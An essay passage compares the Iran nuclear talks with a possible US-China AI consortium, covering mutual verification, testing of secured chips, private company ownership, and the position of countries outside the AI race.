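The six powers that negotiated with Iran were much stronger than Iran and could impose sanctions, threaten force and offer to withdraw both. No outside group has such power over the United States and China, the two leading AI states. Either could leave a consortium and continue alone with the companies and chips it already has.

An AI consortium could avoid some of Iran's objections because Washington and Beijing could apply the same rules to each other. Iran was asked to accept inspections and limits that its opponents did not accept for themselves. Both potential attackers could also be members, whereas no plan for Iran included Israel as a member. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. This is plausible if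 each can see what the other is doing. Otherwise, each has reason to suspect a secret project and start its own.

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the AI diplomacy of the United States and China as moving apart. Yet by September 2026, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

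Rivals can also cooperate on inspection before they agree on limits. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the example of 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions while still competing in weapons. Both gained from instruments they could trust. American and Chinese engineers could test secured chips in the same way, without either government first giving up its AI project.

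Iran's atomic energy organisation could sign for the whole Iranian programme, but an AI consortium would be harder to negotiate because private companies own most of the leading American models and employ the people who make them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that critics of an IAEA for AI often raise this point, along with the speed of AI development. A government that joined an AI consortium would have to buy these companies, regulate them closely or persuade them to take part.

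Iran's position is a better guide to the position of countries outside the AI race. Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. If the leading states asked these countries to give up frontier projects in return for access, they would face the choice Russia offered Iran in 2005. They would probably ask for what Iran wanted then, a share of the technical work as well as the product. Most have no advanced AI project to give up, so they would have less to bargain with than Iran had, but the leading states would also have less reason to threaten them.
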